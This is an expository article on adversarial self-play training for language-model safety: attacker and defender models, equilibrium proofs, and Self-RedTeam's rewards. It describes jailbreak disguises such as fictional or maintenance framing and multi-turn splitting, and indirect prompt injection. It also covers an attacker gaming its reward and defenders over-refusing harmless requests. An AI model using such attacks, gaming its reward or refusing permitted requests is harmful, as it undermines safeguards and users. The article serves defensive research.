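# Adversarial self-play for out-of-distribution robustness in neural networks

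## Self-play, adversaries and distribution shift

Adversarial self-play trains a neural network against an opponent, often a copy of the same network, that earns reward by making the network fail. The network earns reward by withstanding the attacks. Once it does, the old attacks no longer earn reward, so the opponent has to find new ones, which become new training material. Researchers hope this will make the network robust, meaning that it still behaves as intended on inputs unlike those it learned from. Most of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and software agents. The failures it addresses are mostly harmful answers and obedience to instructions that an outsider has planted.

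### Why networks fail away from their training data

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the desired outputs and gradually changes the weights to reduce the error, or loss. The examples come from a source such as a photo collection, text from the web or a driving simulator. The training distribution describes the kinds of input that source yields and how often it yields each. Developers usually test a network on new examples from the same source, so a good score shows that the network can handle similar inputs.

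A network's performance on its training distribution shows little about how it will perform elsewhere. Many different functions agree on the training examples and disagree away from them, and training settles on one of these using whatever regularities lower the loss. If the cows in a photo collection nearly always stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this problem in robotics called the "reality gap". An agent trained in a simulator performs worse outside it because the simulator imitates the world imperfectly.

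The usual name for such inputs is "out of distribution". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term for data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. Work on self-play needs a slightly wider definition that includes any input from a different source or process. An attacker's inputs then qualify even when each one looks ordinary, because they come from a search for failures and the training data does not.

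### Attacks, and training on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model gets it wrong. For images, the modification can be too small for a person to notice. Given an image $x$, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ that raises the loss as much as possible while differing from $x$ by no more than a small limit $\epsilon$. This is easy with access to the weights, because the attacker can calculate which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. Physical objects are vulnerable too. Vassilev and colleagues list stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs.

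Text-based attacks on language models include jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to try to get around the restrictions on a model's output, for instance by presenting a request the model would refuse as part of a story. Prompt injections are possible because many systems combine text from several parties into one input, such as the developer's instructions, the user's request and sometimes a web page. The attacker puts instructions into a less trusted part of the input, hoping that the model will follow them over the others. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, which the user types in, from indirect ones, which are in third-party material such as a search result or a file that an agent reads. The user may be the victim of an indirect injection without knowing it.

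Adversarial training is the obvious countermeasure: generate attacks during training and teach the model the right response to them. For a classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, correct label $y$ and loss $L$, the standard form is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst input near each training example. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks in the inner step give a more resilient model. They also note that this resilience usually comes with lower accuracy on unmodified data and always requires a lot of computation.

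The inner search in this formula already acts as an opponent, but it starts afresh on every example and keeps nothing of what worked on the last. It also depends on the budget $\epsilon$, which has no good equivalent for text, because changing every word of a request can preserve its meaning while changing one word can reverse it. The language-model versions therefore replace the inner search with a second player that learns. Both players usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. This suits text because it requires only a score, which is often all that one can get, and not a correct answer supplied in advance.

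### Self-play, from board games to robustness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. The idea is about as old as machine learning. In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel split his checkers program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted how it scored positions after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring, so Alpha then faced a stronger opponent. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon network, described in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, started from random weights and learned from the results of games against itself.

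The best-known example of self-play is in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo began with supervised learning on a database of games by strong human players, then turned to self-play. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied the same approach to both games. AlphaGo Zero learned faster than AlphaGo had, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes this to the order of the training examples. A beginner that plays a copy of itself faces beginner's moves, and the copy improves as the beginner does, so the examples progress from easy to hard without anyone sorting them. A database of expert games has no such order, so the learner has to go from beginner to expert play in one step.

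Researchers use the same self-play method for robustness, but with a different game. An attacker looks for inputs that make a defender fail, and the defender learns not to fail on them. The game is usually close to zero-sum, meaning that one player gains what the other loses. Unlike in Go, the two players have different moves and goals, and usually only the defender is deployed to the public. The game also has no fixed rules for deciding who won, so a classifier or language model has to judge whether the defender's response was a failure. Because these judgments determine the rewards, both players learn the judge's standard of harm, including its mistakes.

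I would not assume that the easy-to-hard argument survives all these changes intact.

Two copies of an untrained Go network are evenly matched, but a language model has already been trained on human text and may be far better at one role than the other. If the attacker always wins or never wins, the rewards hardly vary and give both players little training signal.

### Three sources of attacks

A model may refuse to write a program that deletes government files, but comply when the user rewords the request to look like part of a novel or a routine maintenance job. The plain request is the seed prompt and the rewording is the attack. Developers who want the model to refuse the reworded requests too need many such rewordings, which they can get in three ways.

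The simplest way to get attacks is to collect them beforehand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, came with a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. A developer can train a defender on such a collection until it refuses the file-deletion request in every wording on the list. After that, the defender has little left to learn from the list, because the list does not change when the defender does. Wallace and colleagues object that such datasets are limited in size and that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them. Training on fixed adversarial data is the natural baseline for self-play, since any advantage of an adaptive opponent should show up in the comparison.

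Co-training uses two models with separate weights. The attacker rewords a seed prompt, the defender answers, the judge scores the exchange, and both models update. Once the defender learns to recognize one disguise, such as a request presented as part of a novel, the attacker has to try another. The models can differ in size. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) pairs a defender of 7 billion parameters with attackers of 7 and 14 billion.

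In shared-weight self-play, a single network plays both attacker and defender. It follows one instruction to reword the file-deletion request and another to respond to the result, and rewards from both roles change the same weights. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built their system Self-RedTeam this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They also give the attacker harmless seeds, such as a request for a program that reads public government files, to reword so that they look suspicious. Without these seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it makes a model less useful.

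Researchers use the term "self-play" loosely. Wallace and colleagues apply it to GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a population of defenders, although "co-training" describes that arrangement more accurately.

### Four kinds of shift

All of this work aims at defences that hold outside the training data, but "outside" can mean very different things, so it helps to sort the cases by what changes between training and test.

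| Kind of shift | What has changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New requests, familiar attack styles | The request, but not the way of disguising it | A fictional frame, common in training, now surrounds a request for a fraudulent email |
| New attack methods | The technique | A computer search adds a string of odd characters to the file-deletion request |
| New formats of interaction | The shape of the exchange | The file-deletion request arrives in pieces over several turns, or hides in a web page that an agent opens |
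| Natural shifts | The users or the world, with no adversary involved | A records clerk asks, in office jargon rare in the training data, how to purge expired files |

The distinction between new requests and new methods matters because a defender trained on attacks that use fiction may learn either to recognize the signs of a fictional frame or to work out what an answer would let the user do, whatever the frame. Either lesson helps when a new request comes with a familiar method, but only the second has much chance of working against a new method. A test that reuses the training attacker's styles therefore doesn't show which one the defender has learned. The distinction is blurry, since researchers may disagree about whether an attack is a new method or a variation on role-play.

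New formats need separate treatment because some attacks can't be carried out in a single message. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) deals with attackers that split a harmful goal into requests that look harmless one at a time, so a defender that inspects each message separately finds nothing to flag. Tools give attackers more opportunities. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack surface that has spread from the individual model to tool use, context and sequences of interaction.

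Under natural shifts, a defender can instead fail by refusing a harmless request, which is the likely failure with the clerk in the table. A defender trained on disguised requests to delete files might well refuse the clerk more often than it did before that training.

Self-play also makes it harder to tell whether a test attack is new. Researchers can search a fixed dataset for anything that resembles the attack. An adaptive attacker generates training data as it goes, and during a long run it may have already produced the method that a later test treats as unseen. Unless the researchers saved and searched the attacker's output, any claim that the attack is new is partly a guess. It is easier to be sure that an attack's format is new. For example, if the attacker could send only one message, self-play included no multi-turn attacks.

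### From image classifiers to language models

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced adversarial training for image classifiers in 2014, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed it further in 2017. Goodfellow's group also published the generative adversarial network in 2014, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to tell them from real data, so each learns from the other. Researchers proposed many other defences for classifiers in these years, but stronger attacks later defeated them. Vassilev and colleagues report that Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 of these defences with attacks designed against them, and argued that new defences should be tested in the same way. In self-play, this requires a fresh adversary, meaning an attacker that begins training only after the defender has finished. Researchers have applied this standard most thoroughly to Go programs.

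Meanwhile, researchers had begun red-teaming language models. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red teaming" to US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. In AI it means a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it. People first did this by hand, which was slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. In one variant, they trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward.

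Perez and colleagues used an attacker and a judge, but they did not update the chatbot's weights. They discussed repairs only as future work. One suggestion was to train the attacker and the chatbot jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, which they thought might greatly increase robustness "by repeatedly finding and fixing failures".

It took about three years for the suggestion to become a busy line of research. Liu and colleagues first circulated Self-RedTeam in June 2025. Its training is online, so the model learns from each batch of attacks as soon as it produces them. Many earlier systems collected attacks in one phase and patched the defender in the next. Liu and colleagues mention two other systems from the same period that use online adversarial training, AdvGame and WaltzRL. *MAGIC*, another game between a co-evolving attacker and defender, followed in February 2026, *Learning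 to Attack and Defend* in June and GPT-Red in July. In October, *Reflections and Fragments* applied self-play specifically to attacks spread over several turns of conversation, which GPT-Red's training had already included in some settings.

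## What the game's equilibrium guarantees

Training a defender on a list of attacks doesn't guarantee safety against attacks outside the list. Liu and colleagues argue that self-play could, in principle, provide that guarantee. They treat red-teaming as a two-player game and prove that a defender at the game's Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt, including prompts that never came up in training. If training reached such an equilibrium, robustness to new attacks would follow from the proof and wouldn't depend on how well the network generalizes. The proof is only a few lines long, so its assumptions are fairly easy to see.

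### The game

The attacker sends one prompt $y_A$, and the defender reads it and gives one response $y_D$. Each player's strategy, or policy, is a set of probabilities: $\pi_A$ covers the prompts the attacker might send, and $\pi_D(\cdot|y_A)$ covers the responses the defender might give to a particular prompt. A reward model acts as the judge and gives the pair a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1. A safe response scores 0 or more, depending on its quality, and a bare refusal scores exactly 0 on any prompt. The defender receives the score and the attacker receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the average score when the two policies meet. The attacker wants it low and the defender wants it high, so the objective of Liu and colleagues is

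$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$$

Here the attacker can send any prompt, whereas in the formula for image classifiers its input had to stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of a training example.

A pair of policies $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own policy while the other's stays the same:

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D) \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D^*) \quad \text{for all } \pi_A, \pi_D$$

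The left half means that the defender cannot raise the average score, and the right half means that the attacker cannot lower it.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 in Liu and colleagues' paper states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least 0, which means it is safe. The proof uses each half of the inequality above for one step.

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores 0 whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium no switch helps the defender, so the equilibrium score $V^*$ must already be at least 0.
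2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular prompt $y$ every time. At equilibrium no switch helps the attacker either, so the defender's average score on $y$ must be at least $V^*$.

Together, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over the defender's responses, the steps give for every prompt $y$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot|y)}\big[r(y, y_D)\big] \;\ge\; V^* \;\ge\; 0$$

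The second step extends the guarantee beyond the training data because it holds whether or not the attacker ever sent $y$. If some untried disguise made the defender fail, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

### Safe on average

The inequality is slightly weaker than the theorem. Liu and colleagues write the proof as if the defender had a single fixed response to each prompt. The average score on a prompt is then the score of that response, and a score of 0 or more means the response is safe. But language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. *MAGIC* points out that the two steps bound only the average score when the defender samples.

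Suppose there are just two prompts. One is an outright request for destructive software, and no safe response to it scores above a refusal. The other is an ambiguous question about wiping disks, to which a careful answer scores +1 and a careless one, useful to a saboteur, scores −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt and the defender always refuses it, so the average score is 0. On the second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender answers well 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time. Its average there is

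$$0.6 \times (+1) + 0.4 \times (-1) = +0.2$$

The attacker would do worse by switching to the second prompt, because that would raise the defender's score from 0 to 0.2. The defender could improve its answers to the second prompt, but this would not raise its score, because the attacker never sends that prompt. So this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender gives a harmful answer to two out of five people who ask about wiping disks.

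How much harm can the averaging hide? Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful response to some prompt, and let $m$ be the score of the best safe response. The average is at most $-p + (1-p)m$, and it has to be at least 0, so

$$p \le \frac{m}{1+m}$$

Up to half of the responses can be harmful when a perfect safe answer is available ($m = 1$), but none can be when no safe answer scores above a refusal ($m = 0$). Theorem 1 therefore protects fully against plainly malicious requests, provided that the judge gives no credit for declining politely or informatively. It protects less against ambiguous requests, where the rewards for good answers can offset the penalties for harmful ones. A heavier penalty would lower the limit on harmful responses, for example from 50% to 10% if the penalty were nine times the reward for the best answer.

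Switching off sampling after training would not reliably help. If the good 60% is spread over hundreds of wordings while the harmful 40% is always the same text, the most likely response is the harmful one.

### A best response to every prompt

*MAGIC* closes the gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium in 1965 for games in which players move in turn. It requires good play from every position that could arise, including positions that the players' own strategies never lead to. In the red-teaming game, each prompt creates a position for the defender, so the condition is

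$$\bar{r}_D(\pi_D^*, y_A) \;\ge\; \bar{r}_D(\pi_D, y_A) \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A \text{ and every policy } \pi_D$$

where $r_D$ is the defender's reward for a single response and $\bar{r}_D(\pi_D, y_A)$ is its average reward on the prompt $y_A$ under the policy $\pi_D$. The attacker then chooses whatever prompts earn it the most against that defender. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies subgame perfection with a familiar rule of reinforcement learning, Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the rest of a plan must be optimal from whatever state the earlier moves have led to.

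*MAGIC*'s theorem assumes that every prompt has some safe fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0. The best response to any prompt therefore scores at least 0. Giving any probability to a lower-scoring response reduces a policy's average reward, so an optimal policy uses only top-scoring responses. Every response an optimal defender might sample is therefore safe. The disk-wiping defender isn't optimal, because it averages 0.2 on a prompt where answering well every time would score +1.

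This argument does not involve the attacker. The theorem shows only that a defender that gives the best possible response to every input never does worse than refusing. The difficulty is in obtaining such a defender. *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Its training approximates the equilibrium by updating the defender on prompts from a frozen attacker, then updating the attacker against a frozen defender. The defender is trained only on prompts that the attacker sends, and the two kinds of equilibrium differ on exactly the prompts it doesn't send. Good behaviour on those prompts still has to come from generalization.

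*MAGIC*'s theorem also holds when the game is not zero-sum, because its proof doesn't use the attacker's reward. This matters because Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), who introduced AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum attacker's task is too easy, since it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. This probably produces better attacks, but it breaks the second step of Theorem 1, because a prompt that is bad for the defender is no longer necessarily good for the attacker.

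AdvGame also suggests another way to cover the prompts that the attacker never sends. Both players pay a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. Paulus and colleagues show that the game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, if one can set the responses to each prompt separately. Under such a penalty, the attacker's best policy keeps at least a tiny probability on every prompt that the reference model might produce and that preserves the original request's meaning. Strictly speaking, no such prompt goes unsent, so the defender has to respond as well as it can to all of them. The defender's own best policy has the form

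$$\pi_D^*(y_D|y_A) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_D|y_A)\, e^{\,r_D(y_A, y_D)/\beta}$$

so a harmful response becomes very unlikely but never impossible. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring one point less than a refusal cuts its odds relative to the refusal by a factor of about 22,000. Unfortunately, a real network can't set its responses to each prompt separately, because the same weights produce all of them. And a prompt that the attacker sends once in a billion attempts will have practically no effect on training, even if it counts in the proof.

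### From always refusing to the ideal defender

Developers need the defender to be helpful as well as safe. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equilibria of the zero-sum game range from a defender that refuses everything to an ideal one that is always safe and as helpful as possible.

Suppose the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer scores higher on average than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything then can't improve its score. The attacker can't improve either, because every prompt scores 0 against a defender that always refuses. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the resulting chatbot is perfectly safe but useless.

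The ideal defender gives the highest-scoring response to every prompt. The attacker's best reply is to send only malicious prompts, where that score is 0. As long as there is at least one malicious prompt to send, the equilibrium payoff is 0 in both cases, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. La Malfa and colleagues instead describe the two cases as the extremes of the defender's payoff. The two defenders differ only on harmless prompts, which neither attacker sends, so a developer could not use the game's score to tell them apart.

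An attacker near the first equilibrium gives the defender little incentive to leave it. La Malfa and colleagues prove that if two attackers differ in where they put 5% of their probability, the average score against any given defender differs by at most 0.1. A defender that faces almost only hopeless prompts can therefore gain at most 0.1 by learning to answer the rest. Subgame perfection rules out the useless defender, because refusing is not the best response to a harmless prompt.

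Liu and colleagues deal with over-refusal partly through the harmless seeds described earlier. In an appendix on the scope of Theorem 1, they also describe a constrained game in which the attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts and the defender "must not refuse benign queries". The theorem as written does not apply to this game, though they write that it applies "verbatim". The first step of the proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the new rules forbid. The second has the attacker send a single prompt every time, which the rules also forbid if that prompt is harmful.

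One can repair the proof by assuming that the rules fix the share of the attacker's prompts that must be harmless. If the defender switches to refusing only harmful prompts, and the attacker changes only the harmful prompts it sends, both steps of the proof work for every harmful prompt. This repair requires a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is a large part of what the training is supposed to teach.

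Actual training doesn't strictly enforce the rules either. It subtracts reward for breaking them, and its rewards differ in other details from the simple score in the theorem. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough penalty brings the solution close to that of the constrained game. They cite the defender's rate of harmless responses, which settles near 100% during training, as evidence that their penalty is large enough. This is good evidence for the first step of the proof, which concerns the prompts the attacker sends, but it is much less relevant to the second step.

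### An unrestricted attacker, a correct judge and separate players

The second step also assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt. In practice the attacker is a language model that training keeps close to ordinary text, so it can't produce some prompts, and the proof implies nothing about how the defender responds to those. Liu and colleagues accept this limit for the constrained game, where the guarantee covers only the attacker policies that the rules allow. The game also ends after one prompt and one response, so the theorem doesn't cover a request spread over a conversation.

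"Safe" in both theorems means that the judge gave a score of at least 0. Paulus and colleagues doubt that judges can score single responses reliably, because there is no ground truth, harm is partly subjective, and scores are inconsistent across contexts. A stricter equilibrium makes a bad judge more dangerous. Suppose every safe response to a malicious prompt scores 0, but the judge mistakes one harmful response for a helpful one and gives it 0.3. At a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender must always answer that prompt with the harmful response. The weaker Nash condition allows the defender to refuse if the attacker never sends the prompt. AdvGame's judge compares two responses instead of scoring one, which Paulus and colleagues expect to be more reliable.

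Finally, a Nash equilibrium is defined by letting one player change while the other stays fixed. Strictly speaking, this is impossible in shared-weight self-play, because an update that improves the attacks also changes the defender. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that a well-posed version of the game needs separate policies. The conflict between the two sets of updates is also a practical problem.

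### Getting close to equilibrium

Liu and colleagues say that Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium and does not promise that training will reach one. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, explain that when neural networks play a zero-sum game, an equilibrium may not exist, and even when it does, gradient-based training can cycle around it or move away from it. They prove what they believe is the first convergence guarantee for a broad class of such games. It requires two-layer networks with suitable random initial weights and a width that grows with the cube of the number of training examples. It therefore does not cover modern language models, which have dozens of layers and start self-play from weights already trained on a great deal of human text.

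In Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof, the players update in turn because simultaneous updates can diverge even in fairly simple games. This favours *MAGIC*'s alternating schedule over updating both roles at once. Garrido-Merchán similarly points out that a learner can treat its opponent as part of a fixed environment only while the opponent is frozen.

Many older convergence results concern an average over all of training. According to *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), the final policies commonly cycle or diverge even when the average reaches equilibrium. In the children's game of matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. If each always plays the best reply to the other's record so far, over many rounds both come to play heads about half the time, which is the equilibrium. But the rule determines each player's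 choice in every round, so an opponent who knew it would win every time. To benefit from the average, a developer would have to keep all the checkpoints from training and pick one at random for each conversation, but developers normally release one model.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a more encouraging result for two-player zero-sum games. With a suitable penalty term, a standard learning method gets arbitrarily close to equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. Text has too many states for this guarantee to be practical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of twenty tokens.

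Exact equilibrium is therefore too much to expect, but the proof still works approximately. Suppose that neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by switching. The defender could switch to refusing everything, so the current average score is at least $-\delta$. The attacker could switch to any prompt $y$, so the defender's average on $y$ is at most $\delta$ below that:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D(\cdot|y)}\big[r(y, y_D)\big] \;\ge\; -2\delta \quad \text{for every } y$$

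The table gives the highest probability of a harmful response that each condition allows, with $\delta = 0.05$ in the approximate cases.

| Condition | Malicious prompt (best safe score 0) | Ambiguous prompt (best safe score +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Nash equilibrium | 0% | 50% |
| Neither player can gain more than 0.05 | 10% | 55% |
| Exact subgame perfect equilibrium | 0% | 0% |
| Defender within 0.05 of its best average on every prompt | 5% | 2.5% |

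A small $\delta$ would therefore be very useful on malicious prompts, but it is very hard to establish. To estimate what the defender could gain, researchers can freeze the attacker and keep training the defender against its prompts. The attacker's possible gain depends on the best result over all prompts, and no search can cover them all. Training a new attacker against the finished defender gives a lower bound. If the new attacker brings the average score down to −0.3 and the original attacker only brought it down to 0, then $\delta$ was at least 0.3. If the new attacker does no better than the original, $\delta$ may still be large, because a stronger attacker might succeed.

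## One round of training, from seed prompt to weight update

Self-RedTeam turns the red-teaming game into a training loop that runs in a few hours on four GPUs. Its rewards differ from the single score in Theorem 1 in several ways that affect what the defender learns.

### From seed prompt to response

Liu and colleagues draw 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The attacker rewords half of the seeds, and the rest go straight to the defender, so the defender sees equal numbers of plain harmful, plain harmless, reworded harmful and reworded harmless requests. The plain requests are included because real users make them too.

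Suppose the seed is the request for a program that deletes government files. The network, acting as the attacker, receives an instruction to rewrite the request so that a language model will comply. It first writes out its reasoning, which might include a plan to present the request as routine maintenance, and then writes the new prompt. A program removes the reasoning and passes only the prompt to the defender, which could otherwise read how the request was disguised. The defender is the same network, now acting as an ordinary assistant. It reasons privately about the prompt and then responds. The judge receives only the prompt and the response.

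Liu and colleagues also trained versions without this hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning reduced over-refusal most on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where the defender answered 85% of suspicious-looking harmless prompts with it and only 53% without it. The effect was much smaller on the three Qwen models, from Alibaba, and on one of them hidden reasoning slightly increased over-refusal. The 94% that Liu and colleagues quote for Llama comes from a version that also had extra supervised training.

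### Labels and rewards

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It gives each exchange three yes-or-no labels. Let $Q=1$ if the prompt is harmful, $H=1$ if the response is harmful and $F=1$ if the response is a refusal, with each label 0 otherwise. The main part of the reward is then

$$R_D^{\text{game}} = r_{\text{harm}}(1-2H) + r_{\text{refusal}}\big(1-2|Q-F|\big), \qquad R_A^{\text{game}} = -R_D^{\text{game}}$$

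Here $R_D^{\text{game}}$ goes to the defender and $R_A^{\text{game}}$ to the attacker, while $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ are positive numbers that set the size of the two terms. The defender gains the harm term for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains the refusal term for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses it for doing the opposite. With both sizes set to 1, the possible outcomes are:

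| Prompt | Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that is not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Two smaller terms complete the rewards:

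$$R_D = R_D^{\text{game}} + R_D^{\text{format}}, \qquad R_A = R_A^{\text{game}} + R_A^{\text{format}} + R_A^{\text{revision}}$$

The format term is positive if a program can separate the reasoning from the answer, and negative otherwise. The revision term is positive if the judge gives the reworded prompt the same harm label as the seed, and negative otherwise. The revision term is meant to stop the attacker from turning harmless seeds into harmful requests, which would leave the defender with too few harmless prompts to train on.

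The revision term does this only up to a point. If it also has size 1 and the format term is left out, an attacker that faithfully rewords a harmless seed earns $-2+1=-1$ when the defender answers properly. An attacker that turns the seed into a harmful request earns $+2-1=+1$ when the defender complies and $-2-1=-3$ when it refuses. Against a defender that always answers faithful rewordings, cheating therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the defender complies with the harmful version more than half the time. Consistent with this, when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, which never learned to resist, the attacker ended up preserving the seed's label only about 60% of the time.

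### Why always refusing no longer pays

On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that always refuses earns 2 on half and 0 on the other half, for an average of 1. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones properly averages 2. One that complies with everything averages 0. The reward therefore discourages a safe but useless defender, which the theorem alone would allow.

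Always refusing is no longer part of an equilibrium either. If the defender always refuses, the attacker does best by sending only harmless prompts, which gives the defender a reward of 0. The defender can then raise its reward to 2 by answering them.

The reward favours answering less strongly as the share $h$ of harmful prompts grows. Always refusing gives an average reward of $2h$, while correct behaviour still averages 2, so the gap nearly disappears when almost all prompts are harmful. This is why the even split of seeds and the revision term matter.

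However, if the two sizes are equal, a score of 0 or more no longer means that the response was safe, as it did in Theorem 1. A harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal. Many ambiguous requests, such as the earlier question about wiping disks, could fall into this category. Making the harm term larger solves the problem. With $r_{\text{harm}}=2$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}=1$, the harmful answer scores −1 and the refusal scores +1.

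### From rewards to new weights

The reward applies to a whole response, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training has to adjust the probability of each. Liu and colleagues use an algorithm called REINFORCE++. For every token it computes an advantage, a number that determines whether training should make the token more or less likely, and by how much. Many similar algorithms train a second network to predict the reward; REINFORCE++ compares responses with the batch average instead, which saves memory. The advantage of the token at position $t$ is

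$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})}$$

$P$ is the role, attacker or defender, and $R_P$ is its reward. $T$ is the last position, $y_{P,i}$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{P,<i}$ is everything before it. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the starting model.

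The sum penalizes drift from the starting model. It begins at position $t$ because a token can affect only what comes after it. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's strength, $\beta$, to a fairly mild 0.01. If the trained network gives each token in a 200-token response about 1.65 times the probability that the starting model did, each logarithm is 0.5. The sum for the first token is then 100, and the penalty is 1 point, half the reward for a correct refusal.

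The next step is to normalize the advantages, separately for each role:

$$\hat{A}_{P,t} = \frac{A_{P,t} - \text{mean}(A_P)}{\text{std}(A_P) + \epsilon_{\text{std}}}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only that role's tokens in the batch, and $\epsilon_{\text{std}}$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the attacker sends four harmful prompts, and the defender refuses three and complies with one. Ignoring the smaller terms, the defender's rewards are 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the attacker's are the negatives of these. Normalizing all eight rewards together would give each refusal and the successful attack an advantage of +1, and each failed attack −1. As the defender improved, nearly everything it wrote would have a positive advantage and nearly everything the attacker wrote a negative one, even its better attempts. Normalizing each role's rewards separately gives each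 refusal +0.58 and the harmful answer −1.73, while each failed attack gets −0.58 and the successful one +1.73. The rare success then counts three times as much as each failure. Liu and colleagues found that separate normalization was critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

Finally, the algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{P \in \{A,D\}} \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_{P,t}\,\hat{A}_{P,t},\; \text{clip}(\rho_{P,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{P,t}\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_{P,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{P,t}\mid y_{P,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{P,t}\mid y_{P,<t})}$$

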